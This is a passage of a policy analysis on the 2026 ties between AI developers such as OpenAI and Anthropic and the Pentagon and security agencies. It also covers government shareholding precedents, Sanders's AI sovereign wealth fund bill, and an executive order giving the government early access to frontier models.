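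Anthropic got only a small share of its revenue from government contracts, which helped it hold out and sue. In this respect it was more like the steel companies of 1952 than a traditional defense contractor, which might not survive a break with the Pentagon. But the designation also affected Anthropic's commercial customers, so the company was less independent than the 1 percent figure suggests.

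In their letter, Anthropic's founders say they work with governments to build up democratic states' technological abilities and provide "a counterweight to authoritarian abuse", reasons that have little to do with a takeover. Observers may suspect that the company also wanted allies who would discourage one, which the founders would have had reasons to leave out of a prospectus. Anthropic's conduct in February is evidence against this being the main motive. When the defense secretary threatened to use emergency powers against it, the company accepted the loss of its largest military customer. A company that valued its government ties chiefly as protection against a takeover would probably have complied.

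## OpenAI and other AI companies that moved closer to the security agencies

On February 27, 2026, hours after the Trump administration turned against Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. Until January 2024, it had banned all military use of its products. Over the next two years, it appointed a former NSA director to its board and signed a defense contract worth up to $200 million. OpenAI said these earlier steps were mainly meant to improve cybersecurity and public services. In 2026, it also said it wanted to calm a conflict between the government and the AI companies.

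### The end of the ban on military use

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policies prohibited "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version still prohibited developing or using weapons but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI made the change as part of a general rewrite and did not announce it. The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) revealed it two days later.

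A company spokesman first said that OpenAI had wanted clearer rules. He later added that it hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. NBC San Diego reported that Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, described the same work at the World Economic Forum. Palazzolo wrote in *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* that the new wording could open a lucrative defense market to OpenAI.

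Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, noticed that OpenAI's old policy ruled out warfare while the new one emphasized compliance with the law. Two years later, the Pentagon and Anthropic fought over much the same distinction.

Fear of a takeover is a poor explanation for this first step. Aschenbrenner published his forecast five months later, and no official was publicly threatening to seize an AI company at the time.

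### Nakasone and the former officials

Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, joined OpenAI's board on June 13, 2024. He also joined its Safety and Security Committee, which advises the board on critical decisions across all the company's projects. OpenAI (2024) said the reason was cybersecurity, including protecting its supercomputers and model weights.

After OpenAI appointed Nakasone, a former NSA director, to its board, the NSA whistleblower Edward Snowden told people never to trust OpenAI or its products again (Roytburg, 2024). Snowden believed there could be only one reason for such an appointment. An obvious innocent reason is that few people know more than Nakasone about keeping foreign spies out of a computer network. Nakasone could also reassure officials who doubted that a private company could protect its model weights, so the appointment may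 have helped OpenAI politically even if the real motive was cybersecurity.

OpenAI later hired other people with defense experience. In October 2024 it hired a security executive from Palantir, which Fortune (2024) described as part of a wider turn toward military work. By 2026 Katrina Mulligan, a former chief of staff to the secretary of the Army, was running OpenAI's national security partnerships. Caroline Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defense, leads its strategic initiatives in the same field, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). These appointments are weak evidence that OpenAI feared a takeover, because ordinary defense contractors hire such people too.

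### The Pentagon contract of 2025

On June 16, 2025, OpenAI combined its work for federal agencies into a program called OpenAI for Government. The company's federal customers already included NASA, the Treasury and three nuclear weapons laboratories, among them Sandia, which AT&T once ran. The program offered agencies custom models for national security and "insight into what's coming next", which amounts to advance briefings on OpenAI's plans.

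The first new agreement under the program was the Pentagon contract, worth up to $200 million. OpenAI (2025) emphasized health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defense, and said every use had to follow its policies. The Pentagon's purposes were broader and included frontline warfighting, according to Breaking Defense's *'OpenAI For Government' launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025).

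The Intercept later sued for the contract papers and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all agreed to build prototypes meant to improve "military advantage" or military decisions. OpenAI's announcement had made the work sound closer to office software. The prototypes became the basis for the tools the Pentagon now runs on classified networks.

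The Pentagon initially committed only $1.9 million to OpenAI's 2025 contract, less than 1 percent of its $200 million ceiling, according to GovCon Wire's *OpenAI Books $200M DOD OTA for Frontier AI Prototyping Work*. For fiscal year 2027, however, the Pentagon requested $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal" and for the use of frontier models on its internal AI platform, according to Richmond's *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI*. That is 230 times the contract's ceiling, and reason enough for a company to want to become a supplier early.

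### The classified agreement of February 2026

OpenAI says it rules out three uses in its Pentagon work: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. The first two closely match the exceptions Anthropic had requested.

The contract wording in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) is looser than that list. It lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had refused to accept. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The directive it cites requires the Pentagon to test such weapons thoroughly but does not ban them. The limit on other high-stakes decisions likewise applies only where existing rules require a person's approval.

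Mulligan argued that naming these laws and policies in the contract would protect OpenAI if the government later changed them. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Charles Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI disagreed about weapons. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policies at any time, and Bullock saw nothing in the published text that obliged it to keep following the old ones. He thought the wording on surveillance was somewhat stronger. OpenAI says government rules prevent it from publishing the rest of the contract, so outsiders cannot determine who is right.

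OpenAI puts at least as much weight on technical controls. Its models run only in the cloud, so the Pentagon cannot install one on a drone. OpenAI chooses the safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen each request and block those that seem to cross a limit. OpenAI engineers with security clearances work alongside the military. Mulligan said Anthropic had depended mainly on its usage policies because the models it supplied for classified work had weaker built-in safeguards.

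These controls are useful, but they have gaps. A classifier may not distinguish the phone locations of foreign soldiers from those of American protesters. A model in a distant data center could still send instructions to a weapon with a working connection. OpenAI's cleared engineers might notice a violation, and the company says it could then end the contract, but secrecy laws would limit how fully it could explain its reasons to the public.

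On March 2, OpenAI and the Pentagon amended their agreement so that the models "shall not be intentionally used" for domestic surveillance of Americans, including tracking people with personal data that an agency has bought commercially. Critics had asked about such data the weekend before, and Mulligan had replied that OpenAI couldn't stop an agency from buying it. The amendment doesn't stop the purchases, but it restricts how the Pentagon may use OpenAI's models with the data. The word "intentionally" leaves some room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

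The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. If OpenAI had wanted ties to the security agencies mainly for protection, it would have been giving up one of its most valuable potential allies. By June, the NSA was reportedly using a model made by Anthropic, the developer the Pentagon had excluded.

Officials may have accepted OpenAI's limits partly because they liked its leaders better than Anthropic's. According to one account reported by Fortune (2026), relations with Anthropic broke down because Amodei had offended the department's leaders, including with his blog posts. The limits also differed, because OpenAI tied its own to existing law while Anthropic wanted to rule out some uses that the law allowed.

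### The disputed clause on refusals

Besides permission for lawful uses, the Pentagon wanted a model from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates". One version of their contract, labeled P00003, called for this, according to Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*. A separate document signed by both sides indicates that OpenAI accepted that version on February 6.

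OpenAI says the clause came from an earlier draft and that the Pentagon removed it after the company objected. But The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the version it received was the signed one, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever agreed to the clause, though both accounts imply that the Pentagon asked for it.

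A model could refuse very few requests and still block surveillance and autonomous weapons. But a contractual target for refusals would weaken OpenAI's claim to full discretion over its safeguards. It would also mean that OpenAI had agreed to give the Pentagon part of what Hegseth later threatened to take from Anthropic under the Defense Production Act.

If the February 6 signature is what it appears to be, OpenAI was already expanding its Pentagon work three weeks before Anthropic's deadline, so its stated wish to calm that dispute cannot explain the whole expansion.

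### What Altman and Karp said about nationalization

Altman answered questions on X on the night of Saturday, February 28. He said he had long thought building AGI might be better as a government project, but that this didn't look very likely on the current trajectory. He called a good relationship between the government and AI companies "critical over the next couple of years". He also said he was "terrified" of AI companies acting as if they were more powerful than the government.

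The remark about a government project is not evidence of a defensive motive. Someone who believed it would have less reason to resist a takeover, although it was also convenient to say to officials who suspected AI companies of arrogance. His praise for a good relationship is too general to reveal his motive, because a company that wanted contracts, electricity or influence over regulation would say the same.

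Sam Altman admitted that OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon "was definitely rushed", and said the company had wanted to "de-escalate things" between the Pentagon and the industry, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman Answers Questions on X.com About Pentagon Deal, Threats to Anthropic*. In that explanation, he gave a defensive motive but did not mention nationalization. Kahn made that connection when he wrote that the fight had raised the prospect of the government nationalizing or coercing an AI developer. Futurism reported that the journalist Casey Newton, speaking on the podcast Hard Fork, inferred that Altman hoped an agreement would relieve the pressure on the whole industry.

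Altman denied that the government had threatened OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). His denial is evidence against direct coercion, but OpenAI had just seen Hegseth threaten a competitor, which probably put enough pressure on the company without a direct threat.

OpenAI's attitude to rivals also fits a defensive motive better than a purely commercial one. It says it asked the Pentagon to offer all AI companies the same terms and to try to settle with Anthropic, and Altman publicly opposed the supply-chain designation. But OpenAI gave up little by making these requests, since it already had its own agreement, and outsiders don't know how hard it pressed them.

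At an investors' summit in Washington in early March, Alex Karp warned that if Silicon Valley took away white-collar jobs and also "screwed" the military, the result would be the "nationalization of our technology". He expected job losses to turn the left against the industry and refusals to work with the military to turn the right against it, until nationalizing it was the one thing both sides agreed on. Gizmodo summarized this as advice to obey the Trump administration or face nationalization, which left out the condition about jobs.

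Karp's advice is good evidence that a leading executive believed cooperation with the military could prevent a takeover. It doesn't explain Palantir's own ties, because the company had depended on defense and intelligence work long before anyone talked about nationalizing AI, and it isn't evidence of OpenAI's motives. Gioino (2026), in *Palantir CEO's rant about the Anthropic-Pentagon feud threatening his company*, points out that Karp also had a commercial interest in the advice. Palantir's software for the military relied on outside models such as Claude, and a ban on Anthropic would force it to rebuild some of its products.

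Altman's hope of calming the conflict came only partly true. Other developers made peace with the Pentagon, but Anthropic remained excluded.

### Google, Meta and xAI

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*. The eight were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that some of the companies were still working out details at the time.

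Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, but dropped that pledge in February 2025.

xAI had received its own Pentagon contract in July 2025, when the CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's AI office, announced awards of up to $200 million each to four developers. It entered the classified agreements as part of SpaceX, which had absorbed it. SpaceX was already a major defense supplier, so Elon Musk's AI business hardly needed a new contract to acquire friends in the Pentagon. Musk did, however, answer Karp's warning about nationalization with the words "Good point".

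In June 2025 Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, became a lieutenant colonel in the Army Reserve, in a new unit of technology executives that also included OpenAI's Kevin Weil and Palantir's Shyam Sankar. A part-time commission gives an executive contacts and some understanding of what the Army needs, but it gives the company no contractual protection and the Army no authority over the company's models.

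None of these steps proves that the companies feared a takeover. Google and xAI had a commercial reason to follow OpenAI and Anthropic into a growing market, and their contracts would look much the same with or without that fear.

### Protests and distrust

Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon, gave Google the first big warning that military work could harm an AI company. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against the project, some resigned, and the company decided not to renew the contract. Palantir later took up the project, so it continued without Google.

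In February 2026, about 70 OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to 3DTested. Leo Gao, who works on alignment at OpenAI, publicly accused the company of accepting "all lawful purposes" and then adding "window dressing" to make it look more restrictive. OpenAI kept the contract, whereas Google had given up Maven. The March 2 amendment addressed one of the critics' main complaints, but it's impossible to tell whether employees, customers or OpenAI's own lawyers influenced it most.

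Some users objected too. A campaign urged people to leave ChatGPT for Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store. That ranking reflects new downloads over a short period, so it is better evidence of a burst of anger than of a lasting loss of customers. In July, Senator Warren's office complained in its *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the Pentagon had told Congress and the public too little about its use of the tools.

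Close ties to Washington could also make foreign customers nervous. The Cairo Review argues that whenever the government gains leverage over American developers, open models, especially Chinese ones, become more attractive abroad because Washington cannot easily interfere with them. This is plausible, but the article offers no sales figures or surveys to support it.

OpenAI's Pentagon ties have not kept some allied institutions from working with it. In November 2026 OpenAI said that NATO was using its models for cyber defense and had processed up to 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) a month, according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models*. The company also works with the cybersecurity agencies of the European Union, France, Germany and Poland. These customers already share secrets with the United States and may see the Pentagon ties as a reason to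 trust OpenAI. A bank or ministry in a country with cooler relations with the United States could easily see them as a reason to avoid it.

### Dean Ball's warning

Dean Ball had advised the Trump White House on AI policy before he joined OpenAI. In June 2026 he warned on a podcast that the government was moving the testing of frontier models into the intelligence agencies and classifying the procedures. According to Richmond, he feared "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated", with "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective". He said he would have had the same concern under any president.

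Ball was describing how the government could take over an AI company without seizing it. An intelligence agency that tests a new model may also want to use it, and a model that can break into foreign networks is most useful while few others have it. The agency would then have a reason unrelated to safety to keep the model from the public. Ball also said that only about 15 people, without deep knowledge of AI, were improvising the policy, though that number is his own impression.

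OpenAI would lose a lot of business if the government restricted access to its models, so Ball's argument served his new employer's interests. He also mentioned that the NSA had reportedly respected Anthropic's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. This counts against the worst version of his fear, since it suggests that a developer can keep some say over its model even inside an intelligence agency.

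OpenAI's official position combines cooperation with caution. In its July principles for national security work, OpenAI warned that giving any government powerful AI "risks concentrating power". A week later its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, supported federal testing of advanced models, possibly through the Commerce Department's civilian center, which would address part of Ball's concern. By September, Altman was calling the government's voluntary review of a forthcoming model "productive" and saying that closer engagement with officials would matter more as AI improved, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026).

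## Government shareholding, from Anglo-Persian Oil in 1914 to the AI proposals of 2026

The Anglo-Persian Oil Company, which later became BP, spent nearly two years asking the Royal Navy for a fuel contract and financial help, partly to avoid being taken over by a larger competitor. Its search for military support ended in 1914 with the British government buying a majority of its shares.

In 2026 OpenAI reportedly offered the US government 5 percent of its shares, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed taking 50 percent of every large AI company. The control a government gets from such a stake depends on the votes, board seats and vetoes that come with it, as well as its size.

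### Anglo-Persian Oil and the Royal Navy

Anglo-Persian began in 1909, a year after drillers struck oil in southwestern Persia. Another British company, Burmah Oil, owned most of its ordinary shares. By 1912 Anglo-Persian had a pipeline and a refinery at Abadan, near the Persian Gulf, but the refinery worked badly and the company was running out of money. The British navy was switching its ships from coal to oil, though Britain had plenty of coal and hardly any oil.

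Charles Greenway, Anglo-Persian's managing director, told officials that without a large naval contract Royal Dutch Shell would probably absorb the company. The navy would then have to buy its fuel from a mostly Dutch group. Greenway had an interest in exaggerating this danger, but Shell was far larger and much better at selling oil.

Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the navy, told Parliament in July 1913 that the Admiralty should become "the owners, or at any rate the controllers" of part of its oil supply. He sent Admiral Edmond Slade to Persia with a group of experts, who reported favorably on the oilfields. The government and Anglo-Persian Oil signed an agreement on May 20, 1914, and the House of Commons approved it the next month by 254 votes to 18.

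In 1914 the British government invested £2.2 million in Anglo-Persian Oil. It spent £2 million on new ordinary shares, which gave it slightly more than half the votes, and nearly all the rest on debentures, a form of loan. Because the shares were new, the money went to the company rather than to its existing shareholders. In a separate, secret contract, the company agreed to supply the navy with fuel oil for twenty years at a favorable price, with a rebate when the company's profits rose.

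The government could also appoint two directors with a veto over the board's decisions. In a letter the same day, the Treasury promised to use the veto only on matters such as foreign and military policy, the naval contracts and any attempt to sell the company to foreigners. Histories of the company generally report that the government's directors never formally used it.

Managers may avoid proposing things they expect a director to veto, so an unused veto can still have an effect. But the company's later behavior suggests it kept a lot of independence. During the oil crisis of 1973, when the state still owned nearly half of BP, Prime Minister Edward Heath asked the company to favor Britain in dividing up its scarce oil. Eric Drake, the chairman, refused because BP had obligations to customers in other countries. He asked whether Heath would put the order in writing, and Heath did not. The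 government sold its last large block of shares in 1987.

Greenway's case shows how a company can bring in the state as a shareholder by asking it for money. A government that pays for an oilfield or a data center will often want something more lasting in return than a purchase contract. India may soon provide a small modern example. According to Kalash, reports suggest its government could take a stake in Sarvam AI, a leading Indian developer that has received public support. Greenway's case doesn't show whether ties can deter a state that already wants control, because he was afraid of Shell and had no reason to fear nationalization.

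### Intel's unpaid grants

In August 2025 President Trump called for Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Days later Trump said he had suggested that Intel give the government 10 percent of the company and that Tan had agreed, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

The government did not have to find new money. It converted $8.9 billion in federal funding that it had already awarded to Intel, but not yet paid, into 433.3 million shares, or 9.9 percent of the company, as UA.News' *Trump considers US government acquisition of stake in chipmaker Nvidia* reports. The price was therefore about

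$8.9 billion ÷ 433.3 million ≈ $20.50 a share,

which was below the market price at the time. Intel had expected to receive most of that money without giving up any shares.

The government can vote its Intel shares, but it agreed to vote as the company's board recommends, with limited exceptions. It has no board seat and no special right to information. It did receive an option to buy another 5 percent of the company cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip factories. This option is the closest thing in the agreement to a veto, because it discourages Intel from giving up that ownership.

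The government is Intel's largest single shareholder, but so far it has mostly just held its shares. Their value rose as high as $61 billion and then fell to about $41 billion, according to Mint's *See the Trump administration stock portfolio that spans more than 40 companies*. Trump told Fortune that he "should have asked for more", according to a Reuters columnist. A passive shareholder can't claim much credit for a rally, although the government's support may have reassured some of Intel's customers and investors.

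Trump's most striking use of power over Intel came before the government owned any of it. He demanded that its chief executive resign, and the chief executive then agreed to give the government a tenth of the company. Intel needed federal money and goodwill, and the shares were part of what it gave up to keep them.

By late 2026 the administration had acquired stakes in 41 companies, according to the Cato Institute. Mint counted 43 deals worth about $30 billion, including some that gave the government only options to buy shares. Unlike the bank rescues of 2008, the program was not approved by Congress, and some analysts told Mint that the legal authority for the deals was untested. Tad DeHaven, who studies the deals at Cato, expects the Democrats to investigate them when they take control of Congress in January 2027.

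### How shares turn into control

Shareholders don't normally decide when a company releases a product. They elect directors, who appoint a chief executive, who makes that decision or delegates it. An owner with more than half the votes can usually replace the directors and, through them, the chief executive. A smaller owner has to persuade others. A 5 percent holding could still decide a vote if the other shareholders split 48 to 47, provided its shares carry voting rights.

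A board seat gives a government information and a chance to argue its position before the board decides. But the seat carries only one vote, and a director normally owes a duty to the company rather than to whoever appointed him.

Unlike an ordinary share, a golden share carries a veto that other shareholders cannot outvote. A 1 percent stake in OpenAI with a veto over the release of new models would give the government more control than a 5 percent stake without votes.

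| | 5 percent, no votes | 1 percent, with a veto over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the holding | $70 billion | $14 billion |
| Share of a $10 billion dividend | $500 million | $100 million |
| Can the government stop a release? | No | Yes |
| Can it order the company to build a new model? | No | No |

The first holding would be worth five times as much but would give the government no say over the company's models. The second would let the government block a release even if the owners of the other 99 percent all voted for it. The government could not directly order OpenAI to build anything, but a veto can get a government many things that its written terms don't mention. For example, the government could agree to a release only if the company first gave the NSA a copy of the model.

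The United States already has a golden share in U.S. Steel, which it obtained for free in 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. According to the R Street Institute, the administration has used it to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. China has gained influence over some of its technology companies through similarly small holdings.

A government can also influence a board without owning shares. In November 2026 the White House was instrumental in getting Nvidia to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to CBS News. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on December 3 the companies that had signed Trump's voluntary AI accord agreed to aim for an independent board committee to review their compliance by the end of January. Both episodes involved company boards, on which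 a passive 5 percent stake would not have given the government a seat.

### The talks of June 2026 and OpenAI's 5 percent

OpenAI suggested public shares before Trump did. In April 2026 it proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings. In early June the news outlet NOTUS reported that senior officials had held preliminary talks with AI companies and that Sam Altman had taken part. According to Reuters, the companies would give up shares voluntarily, and the returns would pay for public programs or perhaps dividends to households.

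Trump endorsed the idea the next day. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he told reporters, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. His officials disagreed about where to put the shares. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted them in investment accounts for American children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Either arrangement could work without the government voting the shares.

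On July 2 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had proposed giving the government 5 percent of the company. The stake was worth about $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation and would be worth $70 billion at the valuation it sought in September. Altman also suggested that other leading AI companies contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it*. This would spread the cost across the industry and keep OpenAI's competitors from gaining an advantage by refusing.

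OpenAI said its offer was meant to share the benefits of AI. CNBC, in a passage quoted by Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), described the offer as an attempt to defuse political pressure in Washington. Techdirt itself described it more harshly, as "Donald Trump demanding a cut to avoid attacking these companies". Kalash calls a small public stake "political insurance", because giving up a few percent may cost a company less than punitive regulation or a break-up.

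These explanations are compatible, since a company could sincerely want the public to benefit and also hope that a president whose government held billions of dollars of its shares would treat it gently. The offer is better evidence of a defensive motive than most of OpenAI's defense contracts, because it would bring the company no revenue. But it is not evidence that OpenAI feared nationalization in particular, because the company faced pressure over jobs, regulation and its wealth at the same time.

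It is doubtful that the shares would protect OpenAI. They would give the Treasury a reason to object to policies that hurt the company, but they would also establish that the state has a claim on the company, and a later administration could ask for more. Trump's regret about not getting more from Intel suggests that a first concession might not satisfy the government.

Anthropic has kept more distance from government ownership. According to CoinGape, a source told Reuters in July that the company had not discussed it with the administration. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Amodei, in a June essay, suggested paying for income support through taxes on AI companies or a higher capital gains tax. Taxes would raise money without making the government an owner. But Amodei also mentioned investment accounts for everyone, and Anthropic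 had earlier discussed sovereign wealth funds with stakes in AI, so the company has not rejected public shareholding in principle.

Trump returned to the subject in an interview with Time published around October 1. Asked about taking stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). By early December the administration had not announced a stake in either company.

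Trump said on November 23 that he would have "loved" a stake in Nvidia but worried about legal problems, and a day later that it was "probably not too late". The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that the government has no large grants to Nvidia that it could convert into shares, as it did with Intel. The government would have the same difficulty with OpenAI or Anthropic. The companies would have to donate shares, or the government would have to buy them or demand them in exchange for something else the companies needed.

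### Sanders's plan for half of every large AI company

Senator Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) on June 18. It would impose a one-time tax, payable in shares, on companies with more than $200 million a year in AI sales. The definition of AI business covers data centers, chips, advanced robotics and models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, so Nvidia would owe the tax as well as OpenAI. Companies such as Google would first have to separate their AI business from the rest, within 90 days according to Sanders's summary.

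The tax works by creating new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to a public fund, which would then own half the company. Someone who had owned 10 percent would own 5 percent. Whenever the company later issued a share to an investor or an employee, it would have to issue another to the fund. The fund would therefore keep its half, and the private owners would bear all the dilution.

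Under the U.S. Senate text of the bill, seven commissioners would manage the fund. The president would choose them from lists provided by Senate and House leaders, and no more than four could belong to the same party. The commissioners would vote the fund's shares and place as many representatives on each company's board as those votes allowed. These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even when this conflicted with the interests of other shareholders. The bill would also protect them from lawsuits for doing so, which would remove the usual limit on what a government-appointed director can do for the government.

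With exactly half the votes, the fund could block any decision that needs a majority shareholder vote, and it would need only a little support from other shareholders to pass one. If the remaining shares were spread among many holders, the fund would have close to full control.

Anthropic would be a harder case, because control of the company lies mainly in its two special shares. The bill covers such shares by requiring that the fund receive half of every class, regardless of a company's own rules. Anthropic would presumably have to issue the fund a second Class T share and a second Class F share. The bill doesn't specify what would happen if the two Class T shareholders wanted different directors.

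Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent a year would cost $350 billion, or slightly more than $1,000 for each American. But the bill does not require the fund to sell shares to make its payments, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from company dividends. Since the fund would own half of each company, the companies would have to pay out about $700 billion a year. That is about 15 times Anthropic's annual sales at its mid-2026 pace. According to Roll Call, Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms are not profitable, so the early payments would probably be far smaller than he suggests.

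Sanders also told reporters that the public could not lose money "even if there is a bust in the bubble", according to the Associated Press's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026). That is true of the purchase price, because the government would pay nothing for the shares. Owners would certainly argue in court that such a tax was a taking that required just compensation.

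Altman met Sanders before the bill appeared, and people in the room said the two remained far apart on the size of the public's share. They also disagreed about its purpose. Altman was offering a share of the wealth, while Sanders wanted the public to be able to stop decisions that would harm it. TAG24 gave the bill "virtually no chance" in a Republican Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January unless both houses pass it. Sanders could reintroduce it in a Democratic Congress, but Trump could veto it.

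### The debate over public ownership

Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders make a case for government ownership that applies only if the AI companies fail financially. They argue that a new model is very expensive to train and loses most of its value within months. The leading models also perform similarly, and Chinese and open-source developers give away models that are only slightly worse. Such a company could be useful to millions of people and still never earn a decent profit. If investors abandoned it, the government could keep its researchers and products working for the public.

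Supporters of a public AI laboratory also argue that it could avoid some of the duplication among competing companies, which train similar models at great expense, and that it would have no reason to let advertisers influence its answers. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI laboratories, though none has had to take over a company the size of OpenAI.

Investors were still backing the companies in December 2026, weeks after Anthropic's successful share sale. But the companies had made huge computing commitments, so the argument could quickly become relevant if sales disappointed.

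The weakest part of the proposal is pay. Schneier and Nathan Sanders would put researchers on civil-service salaries and let anyone who objected leave. But they also argue that the companies are worth saving because of their talented staff. A crash might leave those people with fewer other jobs to take, although Google and foreign developers could still hire many of them.

Readers of Schneier's blog raised other objections. One noted that the government was already running a $1.9 trillion deficit and predicted that private buyers would take the useful parts of a failed company. Another thought the current administration would use a nationalized developer for authoritarian control. A third, who liked the idea in principle, replied that other countries run public enterprises successfully and that a future American government might do so too. None of them explained how a public AI company created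 under a good government could be kept out of the hands of a bad one.

Senator Sanders argues that the public should own part of the AI companies because they built their models from books, songs, computer code and conversations that all of humanity produced. His argument applies whether or not the companies are failing. It is a decent argument for sharing the money, but a less direct one for giving officials shareholder votes, because a tax would also share the money.

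The R Street Institute prefers broad taxes and general regulation for that reason. Sanders replies that the public also needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to dangerous developments. Congress could provide that through safety laws, but those have to describe in advance what they forbid, whereas a shareholder can respond to a plan nobody foresaw.

R Street mainly objects that political ownership would damage competition. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who argued that officials responsible for an industry's performance start to protect the companies already in it. President Carter put Kahn in charge of the board that regulated airline routes and fares, and Kahn concluded that the board should be abolished. The airlines were private, so the example is about regulation, but owning shares would add the conflict of interest that Kalash warns about. DeHaven compares a government in that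 position to a referee with a stake in one of the teams.

Kalash's proposed separate fund is meant to avoid this conflict. R Street could cite U.S. Steel as evidence that politicians use whatever powers they have, but that deal included a veto, which Kalash's design would exclude. The Intel agreement is closer to his proposal, and the government has so far left Intel's management largely alone, though one year is a short test and Trump could try to renegotiate the terms. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which Sanders cites as a model, limits its stake in any public company to 10 percent.

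Free speech is a stronger reason to limit the government's voting power in AI companies than in steel companies. A government shareholder could press an AI company to change how its chatbot answers questions about an election or a war. R Street warns of this, citing threats by the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to revoke broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the war with Iran. But the government owns no shares in those broadcasters, so preventing it from owning shares in AI companies would not be enough to prevent similar pressure over their chatbots' answers.

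## US government influence over AI releases, June to December 2026

Between June and December 2026, the US government gained influence over when American companies could release their most capable AI models, without owning shares in OpenAI or Anthropic. It invited developers to hand over new models early, imposed restrictions that led Anthropic to switch off two models for 19 days, and got six companies to promise better internal controls. Only the restrictions on Anthropic were compulsory, but they made the two voluntary measures harder to refuse.

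### The executive order and its 30-day window

President Trump planned to sign his AI executive order on May 21 but postponed the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the order. He had reportedly taken calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). He signed a narrower version on June 2.

The order covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also unusually good at hacking. The text in the Federal Register sets no threshold for these abilities. Officials must develop a classified set of tests, and the NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other agencies. Officials share test results with developers only "as appropriate", so a company could learn that its model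 had crossed the threshold without learning where the threshold was.

Officials had until August 1 to design the tests and a voluntary framework. Under the framework, a developer can ask whether an unfinished model is covered, give the government access to it, and help officials choose the "trusted partners" that get it next, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

The government can have the model for up to 30 days before the partners get it, so the public may wait longer. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can then have the model before its general release. If they had it for 30 days, for example, and the government had used all of its 30, the general release would come 60 days after the developer handed the model to the government. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) suggests that developers consider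 allowing for the government's 30 days in their release schedules.

The order does not penalize companies that decline to take part. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this could leave gaps if major developers stay out, and that the review may be too short to find the risks in the models that companies do submit. The order states that it authorizes no mandatory license, but it also preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

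Taking part has drawbacks besides delay. The Congressional Research Service expects officials to ask probing questions about a model's design, training data and safety tests, and notes that collecting these details on government systems could attract hackers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still welcomed the order in public, and all called it an important step, according to Fortune (2026).

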